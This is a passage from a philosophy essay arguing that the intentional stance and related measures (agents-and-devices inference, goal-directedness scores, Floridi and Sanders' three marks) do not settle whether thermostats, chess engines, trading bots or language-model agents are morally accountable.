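Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to do this, and List's footnote refers to their paper. A "device" description states directly how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. An "agent" description instead gives the system a goal and works out which actions would best achieve it, while allowing for some proportion of mistakes. Each kind of description gives a probability to the behaviour that the observer actually saw. If the observer starts out with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

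probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

Suppose an observer watches a system make 20 moves, and the agent description gave each move a probability of 0.8 while the device description gave each 0.5. Then A is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, and D is 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095. The evidence favours the agent description by (0.8/0.5)²⁰, or about 12,000 to 1, because a moderate advantage on each move multiplies over the 20 moves.

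A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls below the setting, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature close to the setting. If both descriptions predict its behaviour equally well, A equals D, and the observer's initial odds stay the same however long he or she watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore place the thermostat on a "knife edge". The made-to-measure goals that McGregor and colleagues describe don't favour the agent description either, because a goal that spells out everything a complicated system will do is no simpler than a device description that lists the same behaviour.

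Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. In the device descriptions, each step depended only on the previous step and on what was directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. The evidence also strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route there suggested a goal. A simple device rule predicted the path much better when the triangle turned at each wall it met, although an observer might have been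 tempted to say that it wanted to avoid walls.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If the comparison included agents that could switch goals, the evidence favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. If every agent had to keep the same goal, the same steps favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. So the result can depend on which agents and devices the observer thought to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective. But it would be odd if an observer's list of hypotheses affected whether someone deserved blame.

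A defender could answer that the observer should include every reasonable hypothesis, just as a court should hear all the relevant evidence. That seems right, but a fuller comparison makes it less certain that the machines will fail the test.

### Machines that pass

One of Orseau and colleagues' own examples is the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without the program's search through possible continuations. It is purely reactive, taking in a position and returning a move. Yet a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues conclude that such a system may strongly invite the intentional stance.

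List's example was a chess computer that maximises a known objective function. The strongest chess engines today score positions with trained neural networks, and nobody can say in ordinary terms why one position scores slightly higher than another. List says that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible", we could ascribe choice to it as we do to people. A modern engine seems to fit that description, but we are no more inclined to blame it for winning than we were to blame its predecessors, so a test meant to prevent overgeneration again counts a chess engine.

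The test excludes B2C2's trading program from the previous section, because its programmer could explain step by step what it did, and that explanation was better than the story about a greedy trader. It is less clear whether the test excludes the learning algorithms that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated. An algorithm's table of numbers explains each order it places. But training can fill two tables with different numbers and still produce the same price-trigger strategy, which is the kind of pattern that Bennett's condition requires. If that pattern makes the strategic description indispensable, the defender must either blame the tables or admit that indispensability isn't enough for accountability.

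The defender could require beliefs and desires to be indispensable for explaining a much wider range of behaviour than playing one game or trading in one market. That would exclude all these machines, although perhaps not language-model agents, which do many more kinds of things. But this would be a new requirement, and the defender would have to explain why accountability depends on how wide that range is.

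### The Martians again

If we call an explanation indispensable, we have to say for whom. Dennett says that someone with little mechanical aptitude may need to think of a thermostat as wanting things, while an engineer doesn't. He adds that even the cleverest engineers may find it practically impossible to think about a remote-controlled space probe without treating it as trying, wanting and believing. If this made the probe a believer, a cleverer engineer could come along and stop it from being one, which Dennett thinks would be intolerable.

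The criterion could also exclude people. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict every particle on Wall Street, and so everything we do, without ascribing a single belief to us. If a system is accountable only when everyone needs such ascriptions to explain it, no human would be accountable once the Martians arrived. The criterion would undergenerate by excluding the beings whose accountability we were surest of.

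Besides the broker example, Dennett uses a prediction contest to show what the Martians would miss. A Martian and an Earthling both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says "hello dear", asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working out details such as how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian. The Earthling is using a pattern that would have held even if the route, traffic or shop had been different.

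Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. A picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. But if nearly every row consists of ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, we can use fewer bits by stating that rule and listing the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if there is a description more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If beliefs and desires provide such a description of human behaviour, the pattern is real whether or not anyone has noticed it, and however much physics the Martians know.

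This is a good answer to the Martians, but it no longer requires the description in terms of beliefs and desires to be indispensable. The description only has to be efficient, even if someone else can manage without it. Dennett himself imagines building a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a single simple rule. We could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or we could just work out the best move for white. Dennett says this saves no more work than we save in our own world when we predict that people will duck if someone throws a brick at them. So the argument that lets people count as having beliefs and desires, despite the Martians, also lets the chess computer count.

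List could object that his redescription was about positions on a board, and that at this level the rule f is as compact as any description in terms of goals. But the only compact way we have of stating f mentions the objective function, which brings us back to his footnote.

Orseau and colleagues face a similar difficulty. If device descriptions may include any computer program, one of them can include a planner, which takes a goal and calculates the best action. Adding the planner lengthens a device description by a fixed amount and lets it imitate any agent description. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore never gain more than a limited advantage from treating something as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions for the computing time they use. But their method doesn't count the time agent descriptions spend on planning, so if it counts that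 time for devices, everything may look like an agent. They propose an additional penalty on agent descriptions to compensate. Whether a borderline system counts as an agent may then depend on the size of that penalty.

List has gradually weakened his wording. In the March 2025 version, viewing a system as a choosing agent only has to be "explanatorily superior to not doing so", and in the abstract of the August 2025 version he asks whether his readers would have "good explanatory reasons" to view it that way. In the March version, he also allows that a successful explanation may be a sign of agency without being what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive. This makes his position easier to defend against the Martians, since their physics could at most remove some of the evidence that people are agents. But the weaker test is also easier for machines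 to pass. AlphaGo's network would pass if goals explained it better, even if it could also be explained without them. List can accept this because he also requires moral cognition before he will call anything responsible, but someone who thinks interpretability is sufficient has no further condition that could exclude such machines.

### Why being hard to explain should matter

Suppose only one engineer understands how a firm's trading bot works, and she dies shortly after the firm loses the source code. While she was alive, she could explain everything the bot did without mentioning beliefs or desires. Now the best her colleagues can do is treat it as a trader with aims of its own. If a system were accountable whenever people could not explain it without beliefs and desires, the bot would have become a fitting target of blame when she died, although nothing about it had changed, and would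 stop being one if someone recovered the code.

The defender will say that an explanation without beliefs and desires existed all along, whether or not anyone knew it. This gives the right verdict on the bot. But by that standard, every human action may have a physical explanation too, even if only someone as clever as a Martian could find it. If the defender replies that a physical explanation would leave out a real pattern in human behaviour, they must explain why the engineer's explanation didn't leave out a real pattern in the bot's behaviour.

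*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed that the robots were conscious. List treats free will and consciousness as separate, and holds that a system could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything. A survey can't show that he is wrong, but this one suggests that people deciding whether a robot is free don't mainly consider how hard it would be to explain the robot in some other way.

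The defender's most plausible reply is that being hard to explain without beliefs and desires is a symptom of something that does matter. People are hard to explain in other terms partly because they can follow an argument, take in a complaint and change their plans, and those abilities bear on whether it makes sense to demand anything of them. But then the abilities make people accountable, rather than the difficulty of explanation, and a system that lacks them could be just as hard to explain. AlphaGo's network is an example, since it cannot take in a complaint about a move.

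## Treating agency and accountability as matters of degree

A defender of intentional-stance accountability who can't exclude thermostats can instead treat agency and accountability as matters of degree and place thermostats at the very bottom of the scale. Saying that a thermostat isn't accountable would then be a good approximation, like calling a table flat despite its tiny bumps.

### A thermostat that learns more

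Dennett's own treatment of the thermostat gives this reply its best support. He first reduces the simple thermostat's beliefs to ones about an unspecified A being too F or too G, then imagines improving the device piece by piece. He gives it an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. He adds some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it the tasks of choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checking the weather stripping.

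With each addition to the thermostat, the state we labelled "the A is too F" follows from more kinds of evidence and leads to more kinds of action, so the mechanism is suited to fewer other jobs. The simple thermostat would work just as well on a water tank, but the improved one would not, because it also checks for shivering people and orders fuel for a room. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, although others remain possible in principle, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

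Dennett finds "no magic moment" in the transition from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it. To illustrate the far end of this range, he uses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except in some way nobody there could detect, such as the chemistry of what they call water. If you swapped places with your double there, you would never notice, just as the simple thermostat would work the same way whether it was regulating heat or water. But Twin Earth has to match ours down to the scuff marks on your neighbour's shoes, whereas almost any substitute will do for the thermostat. Dennett concludes that the difference between the thermostat and us is a very large difference of degree.

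Along this series, a system's states become more specifically about particular things, but it is less clear that the system becomes more accountable. In the earlier example, a tenant fell ill because the landlord had set the thermostat to twelve degrees. If an improved thermostat could see the tenant shivering, we could no longer excuse it on the grounds that it had no beliefs about cold people. But it would treat the shivering only as evidence about the temperature, like a reading from another thermometer. Adding weather forecasts and fuel contracts would make its beliefs about heating more definite, but it still might never treat the tenant's suffering as a reason to override the landlord.

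Things at the bottom of a series may have none of a property that things at the top have, even if there is no exact point at which the property appears. For example, a single plank is not slightly a boat, though there may be no exact moment when a boatbuilder's planks become one.

### Five dimensions instead of one

It is also hard to put thermostats, animals and people on a single scale of agency. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency as a profile on five dimensions:

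- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them against disturbance. Dung follows Dennett here, and asks only whether ascribing goals helps us predict, understand or control the system. At a higher level, the system chooses actions by working out the value of their likely outcomes.
- **Autonomy.** The system starts its own activity and, at higher levels, relies more on learning than on what its designers built in.
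- **Efficacy.** It affects the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning.** It makes decisions that depend on one another in pursuit of distant goals.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons. Dung suggests that a system does so if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Chess engines and all living things are at least minimally goal-directed, but pocket calculators are not. A language model without added tools lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and produces only text.

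On this account, one system literally has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither of two systems meets this condition. According to Dung, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension. A cat is highly autonomous and affects the world directly, but presumably can't reflect on its reasons. So neither has more agency than the other. Yet if a locked-in person used eye movements to spell out a malicious lie, we could blame them as we would anyone else, whereas we don't think a cat is accountable for anything.

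The defender could add the five scores together to get one number. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality | Total | Total with efficacy × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 26 | 42 |
| Locked-in person | 9 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 38 | 38 |

The person has more agency than the cat if all dimensions count equally, but less if efficacy counts three times. We can't work out the right weights from facts about cats or people. If the defender picks the weights that best match our existing judgements about blame, those judgements determine the amount of agency, so the amount of agency can't explain them. Putting all the weight on intentionality would give the right order, but a system needs far more than interpretability to score well on that dimension. Dung does not offer the account as a theory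 of blame, and he sets moral agency aside as a special form that agency in general doesn't require.

### Agency, eligibility and blame

The reply that agency and accountability come in degrees conflates three things that might vary: how much of an agent a system is, how far it is eligible for blame at all, and how much blame it deserves for a particular act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates the criteria for being a moral agent from the conditions under which a moral agent is responsible for a particular thing.

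Blame for a particular act comes in degrees. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) imagine two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia, who has serious depression, was struggling to get off the couch, while Thomas was watching a favourite film and didn't feel like leaving. Both are to blame, but Thomas more so. Coates and Swenson explain this by how readily each would have acted on a good enough reason to go. Marcia had some ability to respond to reasons, since she would have left her apartment for a million dollars or if it had been on fire, but it would have taken a bigger change in circumstances to get her to leave than to get Thomas to.

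A person's degree of agency doesn't determine how much blame they deserve. Someone can keep a borrowed pen and betray a friend in the same afternoon, and deserve more blame for the betrayal even though they were equally an agent in both. Oscar, the safety engineer, deserved no blame for the explosion because he couldn't have known the theorem that would have warned him of it, but this didn't make him less of an agent.

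The amount of agency doesn't determine eligibility either, as the cat and the locked-in person illustrate. Philosophers disagree about whether eligibility itself comes in degrees. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory Coates and Swenson build on, hold that any agent who passes a minimum is responsible, and that only blameworthiness varies above it. Eligibility would then be a range property, which everyone above the minimum has equally. Coates and Swenson think that responsibility varies too, and that young adolescents have less of it than adults. But they also require an agent to meet a minimum to be responsible "to any degree at all". A thermostat can't recognise moral reasons, so on either view it has no responsibility, rather than a very small amount.

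### What to do with the remainder

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person has 1 unit of agency, a thermostat has 0.01, and accountability is proportional to agency. A thermostat then has a hundredth of a person's accountability. If accountability adds up across agents, the thousand thermostats in a large office building have 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 persons' worth, and when the building is cold they are together as accountable as ten caretakers.

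The defender can reply, with good reason, that we shouldn't add up status across separate systems, because not everything that comes in degrees adds up. Two cups of tea at 40°C don't make a pot at 80°C. Eligibility for blame seems similar, because it depends on what a single agent can understand and do. A thousand mice together can't understand a promise. An organised group, such as a firm, may be an agent in its own right, but a thousand thermostats that never communicate are not organised.

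It is harder to deny that one system's blame adds up over time. A landlord who leaves tenants cold on a hundred nights deserves much more blame than one who does it once. If a thermostat deserved a hundredth of a person's blame for each cold night, after a hundred nights it might deserve as much as a person does for one. The defender could say that repetition makes the landlord worse because he had many chances to reconsider. That is plausible, but it makes blame depend on the ability to reconsider, which the thermostat completely lacks.

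Sharing blame raises another difficulty. Suppose a caretaker turns down all thousand thermostats on a freezing night, and the pipes burst. If each thermostat is a hundredth as accountable as the caretaker, and blame divides in proportion to accountability, the caretaker gets only about 9 per cent of it and could have reduced that share by installing more thermostats. The defender can answer that blame isn't a fixed amount to share out, since two people who commit a robbery together can each be fully to blame for it. The caretaker can then be fully to blame too, but each thermostat is still a hundredth as accountable as the caretaker.

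Holding even a single thermostat slightly accountable is absurd, before we add up the accountability of many thermostats. A defender may reply that such a small amount can be ignored, like a paper clip's gravitational pull on the Earth. But even slight blame makes certain responses fitting. If a colleague carelessly lets a door close in your face, it is fitting to feel mildly annoyed and to expect a quick "sorry". If thermostats were slightly accountable, it would also be fitting to resent them slightly and to expect brief apologies from them.

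A steeper formula would shrink the remainder. If accountability equals agency to the tenth power, a thermostat with 0.01 units of agency has 10⁻²⁰ units of accountability, and a billion billion thermostats together have only a hundredth of a person's accountability. But a person with 0.9 units of agency would have only about 0.35 units of accountability. The formula would therefore reduce overgeneration at the risk of undergeneration, and the idea of interpretability gives no reason to choose the tenth power.

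Another option is a scale with a real zero. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. For purpose, systems that represent no goal and merely react are at level 0, and those that sustain self-directed agency across contexts are at level 4. If a simple thermostat counted as merely reacting, it would score 0 for purpose, leaving no remainder on that measure to add up. Adding levels would make little sense anyway, since level 4 is not necessarily twice as much as level 2. But this scale removes the remainder by placing a cutoff above the thermostat, and the degree reply was supposed to avoid needing a cutoff.

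### Measuring goal-directedness

The agency scores used so far were invented on the assumption that a thermostat would score close to zero. Researchers have developed real measures of goal-directedness, one ingredient of agency, and a thermostat may score surprisingly well on them.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that ascribing goals is justified when it helps with prediction. The agents-and-devices comparison estimated the probability that a system is an agent, whereas this method scores how strongly its choices point to a particular goal. The researcher first picks the decisions to examine and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome to represent the goal. For each level of success, the researcher finds the behaviour that achieves that level on average but is otherwise as random as possible. These behaviours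 serve as models of agents that pursue the goal with varying competence. The score compares the model that best predicts the system's choices with pure guesswork:

score = average total, over all decisions, of [log *p* − log (1/*n*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the best model gave to the choice the system made, and *n* is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 per cent. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the move the mouse actually makes, the average natural logarithm of *p* is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are about 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

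MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero if the system chooses completely at random, or if its choices can't affect the goal. The score reaches its maximum, the sum of log *n* over all decisions, if there is always a single best choice and the system always makes it. (A system that always makes the single worst choice gets the same score, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.)

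Someone deciding whether to lie has two options and can therefore score at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A chess engine that finds the only best move among 30 legal moves scores log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, and over forty such moves it scores about 196 bits. A person who lied at random half the time would score zero, as a coin would, although we could blame them for every lie.

A thermostat could score even higher. If it sets the heating to on or off once a minute, and only one setting is correct each time, a perfect thermostat scores 1,440 bits a day. If accountability were proportional to this score, the thermostat would be far more accountable for a day's heating than the liar is for a lie.

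The defender could divide each score by the maximum available, so that bigger or more numerous decisions don't count for more. But then the thermostat, the chess engine and a person who lies whenever lying benefits them would all score 1.

The defender could also say that the liar really chose among thousands of possible sentences. That would raise the maximum score, but it would make accountability depend on how finely someone else described the options. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is highly sensitive to the choice of variables. If the researcher allows complicated enough goals, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They therefore advise treating the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and note that larger decision problems offer more opportunity to observe it.

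The chess engine scores high because forty excellent moves are overwhelming evidence that it isn't moving at random. But more evidence of something doesn't mean there is more of it, just as a burglar caught on five cameras is no guiltier than one caught on a single camera.

One of their experiments shows another mismatch with blame. A simulated agent crossed a grid toward a goal region next to a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region, the agent's score for reaching it fell, even though it still behaved optimally, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. In contrast, the easier it would have been to do the right thing, the more we usually blame someone for not doing it.

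Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because it only measures how well a modelling framework fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that wants cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or just to have it. They also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If one mouse moves away, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and its rival has to work out which. They object that MacDermott and colleagues' framework treats each agent as if other agents' decisions didn't affect what it wants.

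Their conclusion seems too strong. Once we fix the goal and the options, how well the goal predicts a system's choices is as objective as any other fact about prediction. But we still have to choose the goal and the options, and whether someone deserves blame shouldn't depend on that choice. The example of the two mice is also a good reason for caution, because blame mostly concerns people who react to one another.

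### Trying hard and falling short

MacDermott and colleagues' score also doesn't distinguish between a system that isn't trying and one that isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

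For example, suppose a model is able to build a 19-centimetre tower, random choices would produce a 15-centimetre one, and the model builds an 18-centimetre one. Its score is (18 − 15)/(19 − 15) = 0.75.

In spring 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all much weaker than today's best, in a simulated world with three to five blocks. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering.** The model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements of their heights were unreliable, so it helped to measure each block several times.
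- **Cognitive effort.** The model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** It had to build the two towers as well. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.
- **Combined.** It had to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing it on the parts of the task separately, for instance by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had done that part on its own.

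Most models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results only modestly, leaving them well below what its abilities allowed.

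This score is closer to what matters for blame, because we excuse inability more readily than lack of effort. But it gives the maximum to anything that does as much as it can towards its goal, including a working thermostat. A low score can also go with more blame. Thomas could easily have driven to the airport but stayed to watch his film, so he would score about zero for the goal of collecting his friend, which is exactly why we blame him. Scoring his pursuit of the film instead, as a defender might suggest, would not solve the problem, because a score for the goals someone pursued cannot show which goals they should have pursued.

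Another reason not to blame someone is that they acted sensibly on a false belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for false beliefs inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated small grids. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. On average, it made the best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest.

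The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model took itself, the goal and the walls to be. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Simple changes to the internal activity also didn't reliably change the model's behaviour, so we don't know whether the maps guide its moves. Still, some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were.

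Other mistakes look more like distraction. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, knowing about this association helps us predict what the model will do, but the association hardly makes the model more or less blameworthy.

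Some measures of agency only track how much a system gets done. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that agency comes in degrees, but that we lack precise definitions of goals and beliefs. Until we have them, it proposes using an AI system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which the system succeeds about half the time. This may be a good guide to what a system can do alone, but it doesn't measure eligibility for blame, since a surgeon who can perform harder operations than a colleague is no more eligible.

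In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured whether language-model agents keep working until they have produced the requested number of valid items. On some tasks, agents with standard control programs never finished, while those with a program that tracked the remaining work succeeded 25 to 50 per cent of the time. If accountability were proportional to this kind of persistence, an operator could make an agent more accountable for its mistakes by changing its control program.

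## Accepting the result: accountability without blame

A defender can also accept that trading bots and perhaps even thermostats are accountable, and say that this isn't a problem because this kind of accountability doesn't involve blame. In this weaker sense, something is accountable for a harm if it is the source of it.

Floridi and Sanders gave this idea its best-known form, which they called "mind-less morality", in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They wanted to discuss the good and evil that machines do without first settling whether machines have minds. Floridi later restated the account and worked through its examples in *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

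### The level of abstraction and the three marks

A level of abstraction is the set of features, or "observables", that an observer chooses to track. An architect and an accountant can describe the same building at different levels, and neither description is right for every purpose. Floridi and Sanders think we can't say whether something is an agent until we have chosen a level.

At any given level, a system is always in some state and has rules for moving from one state to the next. It is an agent at that level if it has three marks:

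- **Interactivity.** The system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without an outside prompt.
- **Adaptability.** The system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

An agent is also a moral agent if it can do things that cause good or evil. Floridi imagines watching two carers on a hospital security camera. Both respond to patients, make flexible decisions and learn from treatments that failed. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One carer is human and the other is artificial, but the footage doesn't show which. Floridi argues that if we can't tell them apart, we should count both as moral agents.

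This account doesn't require beliefs, desires, or even goals. Floridi says he could have added goals as a fourth condition, but machines would meet it too, and leaving it out makes the account easier to apply to organisations. So a defender of the sufficiency thesis who uses this account gets a kind of accountability that doesn't depend on interpretability.

### Four devices

Floridi's example of a learning machine is Menace, which Donald Michie described in 1961. It plays noughts and crosses with 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. The beads in each box stand for possible moves, and the operator draws one at random to choose the next move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads for those moves, and eventually Menace stops losing.

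Menace's learning isn't visible in a single game, but someone who watches a long series of games sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is adaptable and therefore an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the instructions will find that the same rules applied throughout and only the contents of the boxes changed, so Floridi says that Menace is not an agent at that level.

The table gives Floridi's verdicts on thermostats and Menace, and the results of applying his method to a chess engine with fixed code and to B2C2's trading bot.

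| Device | What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | 30 seconds of video | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hospital thermostat | Patients' data, temperature, its state and its output | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed chess engine | Many games | Yes | Yes | No |
| Menace | One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Menace | Many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menace | Many games, the beads and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
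| Trading bot | Its completed trades | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| Trading bot | Its code and the order book | Yes | Doubtful | No |

Neither thermostat is an agent at these levels, although Floridi says a futuristic one that could regulate its own criteria would be. A box of beads can be an agent, but the chess engine isn't one, however well it plays, because it uses the same rules in its thousandth game as in its first.

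The verdict on the trading bot depends on the level at which it is described. A rival who saw only its completed trades might conclude that it had learned to exploit desperate buyers, but Boonen, who wrote the code, knew that it had included the fallback price from the start.

Floridi notes that companies now hide the code of most software from its users, so he thinks the level at which users see it is appropriate. But then publishing a program's code could stop it being an agent, at least for anyone who read the code. The indispensability test had the same problem when a firm lost its bot's source code.

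Floridi replies that choosing a level isn't a matter of taste, because a level is a tool for a purpose and some tools do the job better than others. Describing water by its chemical composition doesn't make it only subjectively H₂O. He adds that if a description at the designer's level ruled a machine out, a similar description from neuroscience might one day rule people out too.

The second reply is a good one, but the first creates a problem for Floridi's own account. If the purpose is to stop a learning program from doing more harm, the most useful level is often the one that shows the code, because an engineer can correct the program there. Floridi says that such a program isn't adaptable at that level, so it isn't an agent or accountable for anything.

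### Judging and sanctioning a machine

Floridi and Sanders judge an agent's conduct by whether it stays within a limit. A "threshold function" turns the observables into a single value, and people decide how high that value may go:

the agent is morally good if, at all times, *f*(observables) ≤ tolerance

(This is a limit on good conduct, whereas a threshold of eligibility for blame would determine which agents we can blame at all.)

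For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 2 per cent, a filter that missorts 30 messages out of 1,000 scores 3 per cent and is morally bad. For the hospital thermostat, *f* is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. Floridi doubts that anyone can reduce human morality to such a formula.

Before using a formula like this, someone has to decide what *f* measures. The landlord's thermostat, for example, kept a tenant's room at twelve degrees. It behaved perfectly if *f* measures how far the room is from the chosen temperature, but badly if *f* measures the tenant's health. Whoever chooses *f* therefore decides whether the thermostat behaved well.

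Floridi separates being accountable for something from being responsible for it. An agent is accountable for whatever good or evil it is the source of. It is also responsible, and so open to praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, but he had tried to avoid killing him and didn't deserve blame. Search-and-rescue dogs are a source of good when they save lives, although to them the search is a game. Floridi says that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable if it had the three marks, but blameable only if it also had a mental life.

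He proposes three sanctions for machines that do evil, which parallel the ways people treat human wrongdoers:

- monitoring and modifying the machine, in place of mild social censure
- moving it to a disconnected part of the network, in place of isolation
- deleting it without a backup, in place of capital punishment

Antivirus software already does much the same when it repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file. Floridi also asks whether to sanction only the copy that did the harm or every copy of the program. He thinks the reasons for sanctioning one copy apply to the others if they will all behave identically, which may not be true of programs that learn.

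### Designers and ordinary speech

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, object that this account neglects the designer. They consider agents controlled by a table that is fixed, partly modifiable or fully modifiable. An agent with a fixed table may look like a moral agent to a user, but its designer can see that it isn't one, and they hold the designer fully responsible for what it does. They argue that the designer still has strong responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

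Floridi can reply that he explicitly says a machine's accountability doesn't relieve its creator of responsibility. He adds that it is often hard to identify a responsible designer, because teams write most software, use components from elsewhere and keep changing it for years after its release.

But his comparison with parents suggests the disagreement is real. He says a serial killer's parents may be responsible for how their adult son behaves, although they aren't accountable for it. Yet he also holds that nobody can be responsible for something without being accountable for it. On that rule, the parents could answer only for how they raised him, just as engineers could answer only for how they designed a machine. Grodzinsky and colleagues, however, want designers to answer for what the machine then does.

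*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* also points out that if people release agents for which no human is responsible, they will have chosen to do without practices that assign responsibility. This seems right, and if so, the difficulty of finding a culprit is a poor reason to make the software accountable. A firm that can't say who is responsible for its trading bot could delay the bot's release until it can.

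Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, objects that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency. In everyday moral thinking, we hold responsible anyone we regard as a moral agent. If so, calling a bot a moral agent invites the blame that the thin sense of moral agency was meant to exclude.

Floridi's best reply is that people already make moral judgements without assigning responsibility. Good parents tell small children that what they did was wrong long before the children are responsible for their actions. That is true, but parents do this partly because the child can come to understand what was wrong. We don't explain to a dog that it has a duty to rescue people. We can correct the child and be grateful to the dog without calling either accountable.

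Coeckelbergh himself proposes asking how a machine appears to us. He argues that we can't see into other people's minds either, so we go by appearances when we hold them responsible. If a robot appeared to have the capacities of a moral agent, we would be justified in giving it "virtual" responsibility and at most virtual blame. He thought no robot of the time appeared that way, and that people should blame users and designers instead. This proposal may overgenerate even more easily than the intentional stance, because a designer can deliberately give a machine the right appearance.

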